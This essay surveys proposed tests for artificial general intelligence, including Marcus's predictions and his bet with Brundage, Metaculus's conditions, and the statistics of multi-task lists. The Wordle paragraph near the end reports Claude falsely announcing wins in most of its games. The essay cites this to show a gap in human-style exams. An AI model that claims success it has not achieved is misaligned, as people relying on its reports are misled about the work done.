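Human sellers can use the same models. The first AI able to run an online shop well would compete mostly with people without such an AI, and might make a large profit. A year later, its competitors could all be using copies of it, and the AI could fail the test without becoming less capable.

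## Lists of tasks that one system must pass

A developer who knows that the test is to run an online shop can build a program that does only that. Several proposals make it harder to pass with such a specialized program by requiring one system to do most or all of a list of very different tasks.

### Marcus's five predictions

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote one such list in 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against that prediction. He defined AGI as a flexible and general intelligence that is about as resourceful and reliable as people, or more so. He needed more practical criteria to settle a bet, so he adapted five predictions that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had just written for someone working with Metaculus, a forecasting website.

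He predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to watch a film and say accurately what is going on, or reliably answer questions about a novel that require "going beyond the literal text". It would not be able to "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen", a task that extends Wozniak's coffee test. Nor would it reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language, where merely gluing existing libraries together would not count. It also could not take "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" and convert them into a form that a computer can check.

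Marcus would lose the bet if AI completed at least three of the five tasks. He argued that if it completed only one or two, nobody could say it had achieved the "general" part. In June 2024 he added that a single system had to complete them. Musk never replied, though other people raised the stake to $500,000.

### The flat-pack furniture test

Lists of AGI tests often also credit Marcus with an "Ikea test", in which a machine looks at the parts and instructions for flat-pack furniture and controls a robot to assemble it. Neither his 2022 list nor his later one includes this task. Older versions of Wikipedia's article on AGI call it the flat-pack furniture test and credit Tony Severyns, while later versions credit Marcus. He may have been credited because of a 2016 issue of AI Magazine that he co-edited, in which the researcher Charles Ortiz proposed a physical counterpart to the Turing test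 where robots build things from instructions.

In 2018, engineers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore had two robot arms assemble the frame of an Ikea chair in about 20 minutes. The engineers had programmed the order of the steps themselves, so the robot did not have to understand the instructions, the part of the test most relevant to generality.

### Ten tasks and a bet

At the end of 2024, Marcus found someone to bet with in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Their article *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks and leaves out physical ones, partly so that the result would not depend on advances in hardware.

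One might expect ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two need an expert, who would have to write "cogent, persuasive legal briefs" that cite no invented cases, or the 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four, at the limit of human ability, are converting proofs and producing "Pulitzer-caliber" books, "Oscar-caliber" screenplays and "Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with little or no human involvement.

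Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Only six tasks are outside the hardest group, so he needs at least two from that group. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, which makes sense as an ordinary bet only if he is more than about 91% sure of winning (20,000/22,000). In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. The money is partly symbolic, since both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins.

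A panel of judges with "broad discretion" will decide, and may take months if needed. As in Nilsson's revised wording, a task counts if AI could do it, even if no company has built the product. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks on the list look more like superintelligence than AGI. A reader commenting on the original post had said the same about the tasks involving books, screenplays and discoveries. Marcus and Brundage claim only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, and a test can be sufficient even if it is far too hard for people. The objection would be decisive if passing were meant to be necessary for general intelligence, because hardly any person could pass.

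The objection does apply to how Marcus has since used the list. When Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied by pointing to the ten tasks. A machine that cannot write a Pulitzer-calibre novel may still be as general as any person, so that failure would not refute Huang. Failing to follow an ordinary film would be much better evidence against his claim, since most adults can follow one.

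### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus asks forecasters when two kinds of AI system will arrive, and gives each a list of four conditions. Its "weakly general" system must:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner silver medal;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to in sentences that take common sense to understand;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
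- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

The second question drops the word "weakly" and sets a higher standard. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, first requires the system to pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, in which judges try to expose the machine and both sides can send text, images and audio. The Longterm Wiki lists the other conditions. The system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or an equivalent, a task similar to the flat-pack furniture test. It must average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject. It must also solve 90% of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt.

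Both questions require a single "unified" system. In the second, as quoted by the software researcher Andy Matuschak, the system must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on a question or "verbally report its progress" while it builds the model. Matuschak considers GPT-4 already a weak kind of AGI and thinks this standard is closer to a weak superintelligence.

The second question can resolve through a public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the conditions, or a vote by the question's author and two experts. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that Astra likely marked the onset of AGI does not qualify as such a statement, because it did not address these conditions.

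Forecasts have moved later and then earlier. In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By late October it was June 2033, according to the page for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and half the forecasts lay between October 2028 and June 2045. In March 2026, a copy stored by the Longterm Wiki showed a median of September 2032. The median for the weakly general system changed less. It was May 2027 in July 2025 and October 2027 by late October 2025. Neither question appears to have resolved.

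In 2025, the expected date for general AI moved three years later even though models were improving. A machine passes a list like this only when it can do every task, including the one that takes longest to achieve, so someone who expects success on the exams and the conversation within a year still has to wait for a robot that can build the car.

### Computer-checked mathematics

Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. He wrote that on 2 September, the day before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The case for zero has become much weaker since then, and the strongest evidence against it comes from mathematics.

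On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes four checks that the proof needed. The code had to compile, and it had to prove the theorem as written in Lean. That theorem had to mean the same as the hypothesis in ordinary mathematical language, and the proof could not depend on a bug in Lean itself. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day.

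This is plainly an important discovery, but it does not clearly meet the bet's wording because a person was heavily involved. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and notes that Alpöge guided the work over several months. He infers that AGI has not arrived, since an AGI would not have needed the mathematician. That inference goes too far, because nobody doubts a doctoral student's general intelligence on the grounds that she needs a supervisor. But Marcus is right about the item on the list, which allows only "little or no human involvement".

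OpenAI's results come closer on that point. Torres cites a Quanta report that the company released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Its machine-generated Navier–Stokes proof is probably the best candidate because the problem is famous. The judges would still have to decide whether mathematics counts as science for this purpose and whether the proof is "paradigm-shifting".

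Converting proofs is a different task, and the Navier–Stokes work is more relevant to it than the Riemann proof. One model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it, as AGI Society notes. The Riemann proof is not an example of conversion. Alpöge released the Lean code without a readable paper, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

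The bet's original wording requires "arbitrary" proofs, which nobody could test. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, he and Davis worked out a narrower version. The machine must convert all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers can rely only on results already in formal libraries, or on results the machine can trace back to them with a limited amount of extra reading, with the limit to be announced. Machines can very probably do most of this now, but converting all 20 is demanding. A system that converts each paper with 90% reliability has a 12% chance of converting them all, and it needs about 97% reliability for an even chance. The judges may also have to decide what to do with a machine that proves the right theorem by a different route from the paper's.

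### Code, games and stories

The 17 million lines of Lean are also, in a sense, a very long working program. But Lean rejects a proof if any step fails, so the machine can detect its mistakes. An ordinary program has to do what its user wanted, which a non-expert may not have stated clearly.

"Bug-free" is also a very high standard, even for ordinary software. If each line has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a bug, a program of 10,000 lines has about a 37% chance of being bug-free. To write such a program without bugs nine times out of ten, the machine can make only about one mistake per 100,000 lines. Few expert programmers could do that, although the task is supposed to be at expert level. The judges also could not confirm that a machine had done it, because testing can find bugs but rarely proves that none remain.

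Companies do not yet trust machines to write code without human review. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study, reported by Ars Technica in October, in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people could not review it fast enough. The study shows that people still check the code, but it does not show how many bugs the code has. A better version of the coding task would have an examiner write hidden tests from the user's description and compare the machine's failures with those of a professional team.

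Learning new video games looks much closer to being achieved. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out both the goal and the controls. With software that preserves its reasoning from one move to the next, Astra scored as high as 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that run cost $18,817, far below the bet's limit. But the games are much simpler than commercial ones, and the bet asks for "almost any new video game", which would include those that need quick reactions.

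New films and novels appear every week, so examiners can easily set the film and novel tasks using one that came out after the developers finished training. However, these tasks have no pass mark. Someone would have to specify how many questions the machine may get wrong, and how to tell whether it knows "when to laugh". For the laughter test, examiners could record a cinema audience and see whether the machine picks the same moments. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus already gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, so Marcus's count of zero is not widely shared, even as a prediction about the near future.

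Lawyers can easily check a brief's citations by looking up each case. But whether the brief is persuasive depends on the reader, and so does whether an obituary is good or a book is of Pulitzer calibre.

| Task | List | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film | 2022 and 2024 | No agreed pass mark |
| Understand a new novel | 2022 and 2024 | No agreed pass mark |
| Cook in any kitchen | 2022 | Not met |
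| Write obituaries | 2024 | Depends on the judges |
| Learn a new video game | 2024 | Met for simple puzzle games |
| Write legal briefs | 2024 | Citations checkable, quality depends on the judges |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 2022 and 2024 | Cannot be judged as written |
| Pulitzer-calibre books | 2024 | No accepted example |
| Oscar-calibre screenplays | 2024 | No accepted example |
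| Nobel-calibre discoveries | 2024 | Arguable, if mathematics counts |
| Convert proofs | 2022 and 2024 | Probably close, 20-paper trial not held |

### Exams, Atari and a model car

Several of Metaculus's conditions also have problems, though they look more precise. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four weaker conditions as met, leaving only the Atari game. He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, but Metaculus requires a single system to meet all the conditions. A current model could very probably match all three results, so this problem is easy to fix.

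It is more doubtful that a system has met the Turing test condition. Metaculus's administrators interpret the Loebner condition as requiring reasonably well-informed judges who try to catch the machine out, but Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk. The SAT condition is hard to verify because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet and seldom publish what it contains, so outsiders cannot confirm that it included fewer than ten SAT exams.

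The MMLU condition relies on a benchmark that contains faulty questions. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it sampled. A system that knew virology perfectly might therefore score below the required 75%, while one that had memorised the official answers would pass.

| Condition | Question | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loebner-style Turing test | Weak | Arguable |
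| 90% on Winograd schemas | Weak | Met |
| SAT mathematics | Weak | Score met, training limit cannot be checked |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Weak | Not shown under the stated limits |
| Two-hour adversarial Turing test | General | Not shown |
| Assemble the model car | General | Not met |
| MMLU, 90% average and 75% in each subject | General | Average met, subject rule flawed |
| 90% on APPS at the first attempt | General | Probably within reach |

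Forecasters' dates for these conditions also deserve some caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that forecasters still expected the proof in 2035 a week before it appeared.

### The arithmetic of passing everything

Suppose a list has five tests and a system passes each of them 90% of the time. If its failures are independent, it passes all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so a system that does well on every test would still fail the list about two times in five. The chance of passing all five could be as high as 90% if the failures all came on the same occasions, or as low as 50% if they never overlapped.

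In return, the list is very good at excluding lucky or narrow systems. A system with a 20% chance of passing each test would pass all five about three times in 10,000. Marcus's rule of three out of five is a compromise between these two kinds of error.

| Tests required | System that passes each 90% of the time | System that passes each 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 59% | 0.03% |
| Four of five | 92% | 0.7% |
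| Three of five | 99% | 6% |

Requiring a machine to pass four out of five tests looks like the best compromise, but it also lets the machine skip the one it could never pass. Under Marcus's 2022 rule, for example, a program without a body can skip the kitchen test and still meet the standard.

The calculation also assumes that the tests measure different things. Following a film and following a novel both depend on understanding characters and their motives, so a system that can do one will probably do the other. Those two tests count as two of the three successes that Marcus required. A list of five tests gives much better evidence when success at one is a weak predictor of success at another, as with cooking and converting proofs.

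If two judges agree about any one task 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent across tasks, they will agree about every task in a list of five only 59% of the time. A long list of vague tasks can therefore be harder to judge than a single vague test.

### What counts as one system

These lists would be pointless if a company could enter a different program for each task. Marcus wrote that three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". The bet is less strict and rules out only "10 completely separate systems". It allows some tailoring for individual tasks, because people also have to learn screenwriting before they write a good screenplay.

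Suppose a company gives the same model to ten engineers, and each spends ten weeks preparing it for one task with special instructions, tools and automatic checks, which is within the suggested effort per task. The ten versions are not completely separate because they share a model, but the one prepared for legal briefs might be very bad at video games. Marcus and Brundage let the judges decide how general such a system is.

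Even when only one model is involved, it can be hard to say what counts as the system. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard software and 98.6% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. At its low setting, it scored 17.5% without the adapter and 98.0% with it. It seems fair to count the adapter as part of the system, since a human player also remembers why she made her last move. But then the system should use the same adapter when it watches the film and writes the obituary.

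Metaculus's requirement that the system explain itself made more sense in 2020, when programs that played Atari games usually couldn't produce language. Today a language model can call a separate game-playing program, read the list of that program's moves and describe them fluently. The model would meet the requirement without having played the game, and its explanation of the moves might be invented.

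One OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof and another formalised it, and AGI Society rightly warns against crediting Astra with both. But OpenAI could offer the two models through one chat window, with software that sends each request to the model better suited to it. Users would then see a single system that finds and formalises proofs, although neither model would have gained any ability.

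To help ensure that a single system passes every task, examiners could require the company to declare every model, tool and instruction in advance. They would then give the system all the tasks without letting anyone change it in between. The system could use any declared tool but would have to decide for itself when to do so. Examiners could also set a task that needs several abilities at once, such as reading a new novel, writing a playable game based on its plot, and explaining which of a player's choices would be out of character.

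## What the tests assume about generality and about people

The proposed tests use very different tasks, but each test needs a reason why a narrow system would fail it. Otherwise, passing shows only that the machine can do that task.

| Proposal | Task | Body needed | Compared with | Length | Why a narrow system should fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Typed conversation | No | Ordinary adult | Minutes | The interrogator can raise any subject |
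| Nilsson, 2005 | The jobs people do for pay | For many jobs | The whole workforce | Not stated | There are too many different jobs |
| Hall, 2009 | Coffee in a stranger's house | Yes | Ten-year-old after a week's practice | Not stated | The kitchen is unfamiliar |
| Goertzel, 2012 | University degree | Yes | Graduate | Years | The machine must learn many subjects |
| Brooks's carer, 2018 | Help one person at home | Yes | Human carer | Ten to twenty years | The household keeps changing |
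| Brooks's planner, 2018 | Design a workplace | No | Human planner | One large project | Nobody has designed one before |
| Metaculus, 2020 | Four conditions | For the model car | Mostly fixed scores | Two hours for the conversation | One system must meet them all |
| Marcus, 2022 | Three of five tasks | Only for cooking | Ordinary adults and experts | Not stated | The tasks have little in common |
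| Suleyman, 2023 | Turn $100,000 into $1 million | No | Entrepreneur | A few months | A business takes many skills |
| Marcus and Brundage, 2024 | Eight of ten tasks | No | Ordinary adults to prize winners | Not stated | The tasks have little in common |
| Ng, 2026 | Remote work that a judge chooses | No | Skilled professional | Several days | Builders do not know the job in advance |

Suleyman meant his test for a stage before AGI, but many people now use it to recognise AGI, and that use needs such a reason too.

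### From a pass to generality

The reasons in the last column rely on four claims: that the task needs many abilities at once, that the setting is unfamiliar, that the tasks are a sample of all human work, and that the machine has to learn during the test. Most proposals use more than one.

To make coffee for a stranger, a robot has to coordinate vision, speech, dexterity and some tact. Coordination matters because, as Davis argues in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a person with two skills can normally do a task that needs both, but a program may not. In May 2020 Google's search engine could name the largest American state and give the population of Alaska, but it could not give the population of the largest American state. Any current chatbot can answer that question, but engineers can still build two abilities without building the ability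 to combine them.

McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, objects that no single task can show generality, however many abilities it requires. General intelligence requires adapting to environments that nobody foresaw, and a machine may do one task without being able to adapt in this way. Making coffee would therefore show intelligence, but not necessarily general intelligence. This objection is strong against any task that is the same every time, but weaker against Hall's test, because each kitchen is different.

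An unfamiliar setting can quickly expose a narrow system. In Davis's example, a beginner at the board game Go would probably play a whole game on a board with 20 lines each way, instead of the usual 19, without noticing. A champion program of the time could not play on that board because its builders had hard-wired the 361 points of the standard one.

A setting can be new to a machine without being very different from what it knows. Adcock (2026), who runs Figure, calls working in unseen places the "holy grail" for robotics, but the 30 homes in Figure's trials were all rentals in the San Francisco Bay Area. They probably have more in common with each other than with a farmhouse in Norway. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* illustrates how much the setting can matter with two races for self-driving cars held by DARPA, the American defence research agency,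 first in the desert and later in a city. The task was still to drive a car, and much of the desert technology was probably still useful, but the new environment required significant rethinking.

Nilsson's test covers all paid work, so it doesn't rely on one setting. Since nobody can test a machine on every job, examiners would have to test it on a sample, and the results would support a conclusion about the other jobs only if they chose those in the sample fairly. Marcus picked his five tasks because he expected AI to fail at them. A machine that did three of them would have impressed him, but nobody could use that result to estimate what fraction of other tasks it could do.

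McPherson describes a proposal by Selmer Bringsjord and John Licato that makes sampling more manageable. An imaginary room contains a fixed set of ingredients, which the machine knows in advance. The machine counts as general only if it can pass any test built from them. If the room held string, wood, magnets and a bucket, an examiner might ask the machine to make a set of scales, and then an alarm that rings when the bucket is full. The machine's builders would gain fairly little from knowing the ingredients, because there are so many ways to combine them. However, a machine that passed might be general only on tests that use those ingredients.

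In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang (2022) distinguishes a system's problem-solving ability at time *t*, *S*(*t*), from the rate at which that ability changes, *S*′(*t*). He calls the ability "skill" and thinks the rate is closer to what people mean by intelligence. One way to measure the rate is to test a student before and after a course, as physics teachers do.

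People seldom need to distinguish what someone knows from how quickly they learn when they judge each other. According to Wang, this is because humans start life with fairly similar abilities, so someone who knows more at a given age has usually learned faster. The original intelligence quotient relied on this by dividing a child's mental age by their actual age. Computers start with whatever their builders put in, so a high score doesn't reveal how quickly they learn, or whether they learn at all.

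A program that learns quickly may still be narrow. It might be able to learn bookkeeping but nothing else, so a test of learning also needs to cover a variety of subjects, as Goertzel's does.

### How much a pass should change anyone's mind

These claims are all matters of degree, since a narrow machine always has some chance of passing. The likelihood ratio is the chance that a general machine passes a test divided by the chance that a narrow machine does. The higher the ratio, the stronger the evidence from a pass that the machine is general.

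Suppose developers enter 1,000 robots for the coffee test, and 100 of them are general, though nobody knows which. A general robot passes 90% of the time. A narrow robot whose builders didn't design it for the test passes 2% of the time. Then 90 general robots and 18 narrow ones pass. Before the test, each robot had a 10% chance of being general. If it passes, the chance rises to 90/108, or 83%.

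The same calculation works with odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds before the test are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.02 = 45. The odds after a pass are therefore 45 to 9, or 5 to 1.

Now suppose the test becomes famous, and the builders of the narrow robots spend two years practising in hundreds of kitchens. Their pass rate rises to 40%, while the general robots do as well as before. This time 90 general and 360 narrow robots pass, so a robot that passes has only a 20% chance of being general.

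| Chance that a narrow robot passes | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a robot that passed is general |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45 | 83% |
| 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 40% | 2.25 | 20% |
| 90% | 1 | 10% |

Builders can make a test less useful without trying to. The man in the Los Angeles Times story who pours coffee by remote control all day is helping to train robots that companies want to sell. That training will also make the robots better at Hall's test, even if no one involved has heard of it.

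Preparation weakens the evidence from a failure much less than the evidence from a pass. Before the builders practised, 10 general and 882 narrow robots failed, so a robot that failed had about a 1% chance of being general. Afterwards, 10 general and 540 narrow robots failed, so the chance was still less than 2%. This depends on nearly all general robots passing, so it would not apply to the college student test.

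Examiners can also recover most of the lost evidence. Suppose they choose another chore that morning, such as changing a vacuum cleaner bag, and give it to the 450 robots that made coffee. If general robots again have a 90% chance of success and narrow ones 2%, 81 general robots and about 7 narrow ones pass, and the chance that a successful robot is general rises from 20% to 92%. If the examiners had announced the second chore two years earlier, and 40% of the narrow robots could do it, the chance would rise only to 36%.

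Wang concludes that each test provides some evidence about intelligence but that no single test is conclusive. Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025), in *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*, are more pessimistic. They argue that researchers always find a way to excel at a well-defined problem with a clear measure of success, and that beating today's hardest tests will bring them no closer to AGI. The first claim is well supported, but the second is too strong, because even in the example with heavy preparation, a pass doubles the chance that a robot is general, from 10% to 20%.

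ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, shows how hard it can be to interpret a rise in scores. In April 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that even the best models scored below 1%. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9%, which is good evidence that models have become better at learning such games. But by then developers also knew what sort of game to expect, and the score does not show how much this knowledge contributed.

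### The big switch

Adams and colleagues call the big switch, a set of narrow programs with a selector, the obvious risk of any evaluation based on a long list of tasks. One of their two replies is that human intelligence might be something like a big switch, which they don't believe but don't rule out. If human intelligence did work that way, finding separate programs inside a machine would not prove that the machine lacked general intelligence, and examiners would have to judge it by what it could do.

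Their main reply is that many of the tasks they have in mind test learning and generalisation. A company could still use a switch, but each program behind it would have to learn a great deal by itself. In the preschool scenario, for example, a machine has to learn to build whatever structure the teacher demonstrates, so a program with instructions for one particular pyramid would fail.

This makes the switch much harder to build but does not rule it out. One program might learn to build anything out of blocks, and another might learn any card game from a spoken explanation, but both would still be narrow. If the teacher then invented a game in which players build towers according to the cards they draw, the switch would have no suitable program to choose, because neither program can handle both blocks and cards.

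Davis's advice to test designers points to the same weakness, since he recommends problems that need two of a system's abilities together. Adams and colleagues list 14 broad areas of human competence, such as memory, planning and social interaction. A company could cover them with 14 programs, but covering every pair would take another 91, and every group of three 364 more. A company that found a way to handle all those combinations with less work would have built something close to a general system.

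The argument works only if examiners set combined tasks. Marcus's five predictions and Metaculus's four conditions list separate tasks, so they rely entirely on the rule that one system must do them all. Brooks's carer faces combined tasks constantly, because Rodney doesn't sort his requests by the ability they require.

### Which human?

Every proposal is based on a human role, or at least a human standard. These range from a ten-year-old with a week's practice to a labour force whose jobs are probably more than any single person could do.

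When a test sets a low standard, a failure is more informative than a pass. A robot with good hands that can't learn what a ten-year-old learns in a week is probably not general, but success would show only that it can match a ten-year-old at one chore. When the standard is as broad as Nilsson's, a pass is more informative. A machine that did every job would almost certainly be general, but one that did only half of them might still be more versatile than any person.

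A test can demand more skill without demanding much more breadth. A machine that writes better legal briefs than the best lawyer has passed a harder test than one that writes adequate briefs, but it has not shown that it can do anything else. The prize-winning books and discoveries on Marcus and Brundage's list raise the skill required much more than the breadth. An ordinary person's most relevant ability is closer to breadth, since she can become adequate at a very large number of things, though she will have time for only a few.

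Nilsson's list mixes these standards. Hall points out in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* that some of the jobs take special training and years of experience, while the average person could start others immediately. A machine that could do only the entry-level jobs would resemble an inexperienced adult, but a machine that could do only the expert jobs would be unlike any person, since any human expert in reasonable health could also pack boxes or wash dishes.

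Several tests require a healthy body as well as a mind. A paralysed person could not pass Hall's test, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Davis mentions that deaf-blind people such as Helen Keller use language in much the same way as everyone else, although they experience the world very differently. This suggests that general intelligence can develop from a much narrower range of experience than most people have. It doesn't show that a machine could do without a body, because deaf-blind people still have bodies.

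The fairest human standard probably specifies preparation as well as performance. Brooks asks for what one could expect of a person "in similar circumstances", and Hall gives the ten-year-old in his test a week to prepare. Most of the other proposals don't specify preparation, so they may compare a machine trained on many cookery books with a person who has never cooked.

### What human exams take for granted

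Davis's warning that human exams leave out what every candidate can do applies to more than vocational exams. Exam writers also set the difficulty of their questions for people, not machines. Around 2020, a program might correctly answer a New York school exam question about how melting affects the particles in a block of iron, but be unable to say whether a watermelon can be folded.

Today's models can answer both, but the argument doesn't depend on that example. Exams written for people almost never give marks for saying "I don't know", for example. A machine that guesses confidently could get the same mark as one that indicates when it may be wrong, although only the second would be safe to put in charge of a pharmacy.

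Perez-Cruz and Shin found an ability missing in Anthropic's Claude when it played Wordle, a game in which a player has six attempts to find a five-letter word and coloured tiles show which letters are right. In late 2024 and early 2025, Claude played 63 games on a computer that it controlled itself. It solved 17 puzzles and recognised four defeats. In the other 42 games, it announced a victory that it had not achieved, sometimes with an invalid word still on the screen. A person who can work out the hidden word can also see whether she has won, so no human test of vocabulary or logic would check whether the player can recognise a win. Current models use computers far better, but examiners would still have to check what they report about their own work.

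Exams can also miss rare, bizarre mistakes. Davis calls them "grotesque errors" and warns that they may not appear until the system is in use. A machine that makes one such error in every 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of completing a 100-task exam without making any (0.999¹⁰⁰). Examiners can usually rely on a human candidate's common sense to prevent such errors.

These gaps matter less in tests that have the machine do the job. A robot that does not know that watermelons don't fold may pass a written exam about catering, but a catering job will eventually require it to fit one in a refrigerator. Longer and more varied work requires more of these unstated abilities.

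### Machines that change the job

Davis adds that machines often change a job instead of filling it. Word processors largely displaced typists without having to feed paper into a machine or change a ribbon. The standard tests for typists, speed and errors per page, make no sense for software. A typist could also give a frank opinion of the letter she was typing, which no word processor of the time could do. Word processors would therefore have failed any test based on the typist's role, but they still took over most of that role's economic purpose.

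This objection is probably decisive for an economist trying to predict which jobs will disappear, but it matters less for someone testing general intelligence. A word processor isn't general, so it should fail such a test.

Employers adapt work to suit machines, which makes it harder to use a job as a test of generality. Davis describes how a firm can get good results from a limited program by giving it only inputs it can handle and having people catch its mistakes. A warehouse might put every product in a standard box and paint lines on the floor for its robots. A robot tested there will appear able to do the packer's job, even though it could not do it in a warehouse arranged for people. Examiners who use a job to test generality need to keep the job as people do it, with badly labelled boxes and customers who change their minds.

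### The case for human roles

McPherson thinks that tests like these are inevitably biased towards human-like intelligence, because people choose tasks they think require it. Wang writes that a robot with completely different sensors and limbs might be highly intelligent, and that testing it with human problems would be "totally pointless".

Adams and colleagues describe a definition of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that tries to leave people out altogether. It averages a system's success at earning rewards across every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to environments that a short program can describe. In the standard version, each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

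This removes the human bias, but also nearly everything people want from a general machine. An accurate description of a kitchen would take an enormous number of bits, so any particular kitchen would have almost no weight. Nobody can calculate the full score exactly, either. Adams and colleagues point out that even if everyone accepted such a definition, it would not specify what counts as human-level intelligence. People are not general in this mathematical sense, but they are very adaptable in the kinds of environment where human intelligence develops. Nobody has worked out how to define those environments formally.

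Human work offers a substitute for that missing definition. It includes thousands of different activities, which people took up because somebody needed them done, not because AI researchers chose them as tests. Adams and colleagues adopted Nilsson's goal because they thought that a detailed measure of general intelligence was practically impossible, and that a pragmatic, high-level goal was "the best we can agree upon".

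Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, writes that human intelligence is "the only model we have" for now, though he accepts that a machine may work very differently inside. He answers the familiar comparison with flight by pointing out that aeroplanes are faster than birds but still can't take off from a garden and perch in a tall tree. Similarly, a machine could be superhuman by its own standards and still lack the abilities that an old man needs from his carer.

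This is a good defence of using human roles to choose the tasks, but it doesn't justify requiring the machine to do them in a human way. A robot that finds the coffee by smell, or reads a whole textbook in a second, should get full credit if the coffee and the answers are good. Most of the later proposals make this distinction, but Turing's game does not, since a machine has to hide its advantages to pass.

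Wang's robot is still a problem, because no human occupation would fairly test a robot whose sensors suited it to the ocean floor. Examiners could reasonably conclude from its failure that it was not a human-level replacement for people, but not that it lacked general intelligence.

### A ranking from 2013

Tests based on human roles also encourage people to assume that what is harder for a person is harder for a machine. In 2013, MIRI listed four tests in "(apparent) increasing order of difficulty". It ranked as easiest the version of the Turing test for Loebner's $100,000 prize, which Muehlhauser expected to involve a 30-minute conversation with sound and pictures.

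| Test, easiest first | Who could do it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test, Loebner version | Nearly any adult | Passed in shorter, text-only games |
| Coffee test | Most ten-year-olds, after practice | Not passed |
| Robot college student | A minority of adults | Much of the academic work done, no degree |
| Employment test | No single person | 41.3% of one sample of remote projects, manual work behind |

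Ranking the tasks by how many people could do them would give almost exactly the same order as Muehlhauser's. He presented his order only as a guess. He wrote "probably" beside the coffee and college tests, and warned after the list that experts had misjudged chess and self-driving cars.

Machines have not advanced in that order. GPT-4 could pass a bar exam in 2023, two years before a language model passed a standard text version of the Turing test. By 2025, ChatGPT had earned a B for the work of a whole engineering course, but no robot has yet passed even the short version of the coffee test. So machines could do much of the academic work in the third test before they could pass either of the supposedly easier ones.

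This does not strictly refute the ranking, because no machine has passed the third test, which would require a robot to attend classes and learn from them. The final order is still open, except that the coffee test cannot be passed after the full employment test, which includes it. But a machine could graduate in philosophy by distance learning without being able to make coffee, and the degree now looks more likely to come first.

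Brooks identified part of the reason in 2018. He wrote that he could pull his car keys out of his pocket without looking, but that dexterous manipulation had proved "fiendishly hard" for robots. DeGeurin describes robots that could already do backflips but are only now managing to fold a single towel, which any person who can do a backflip can also do.

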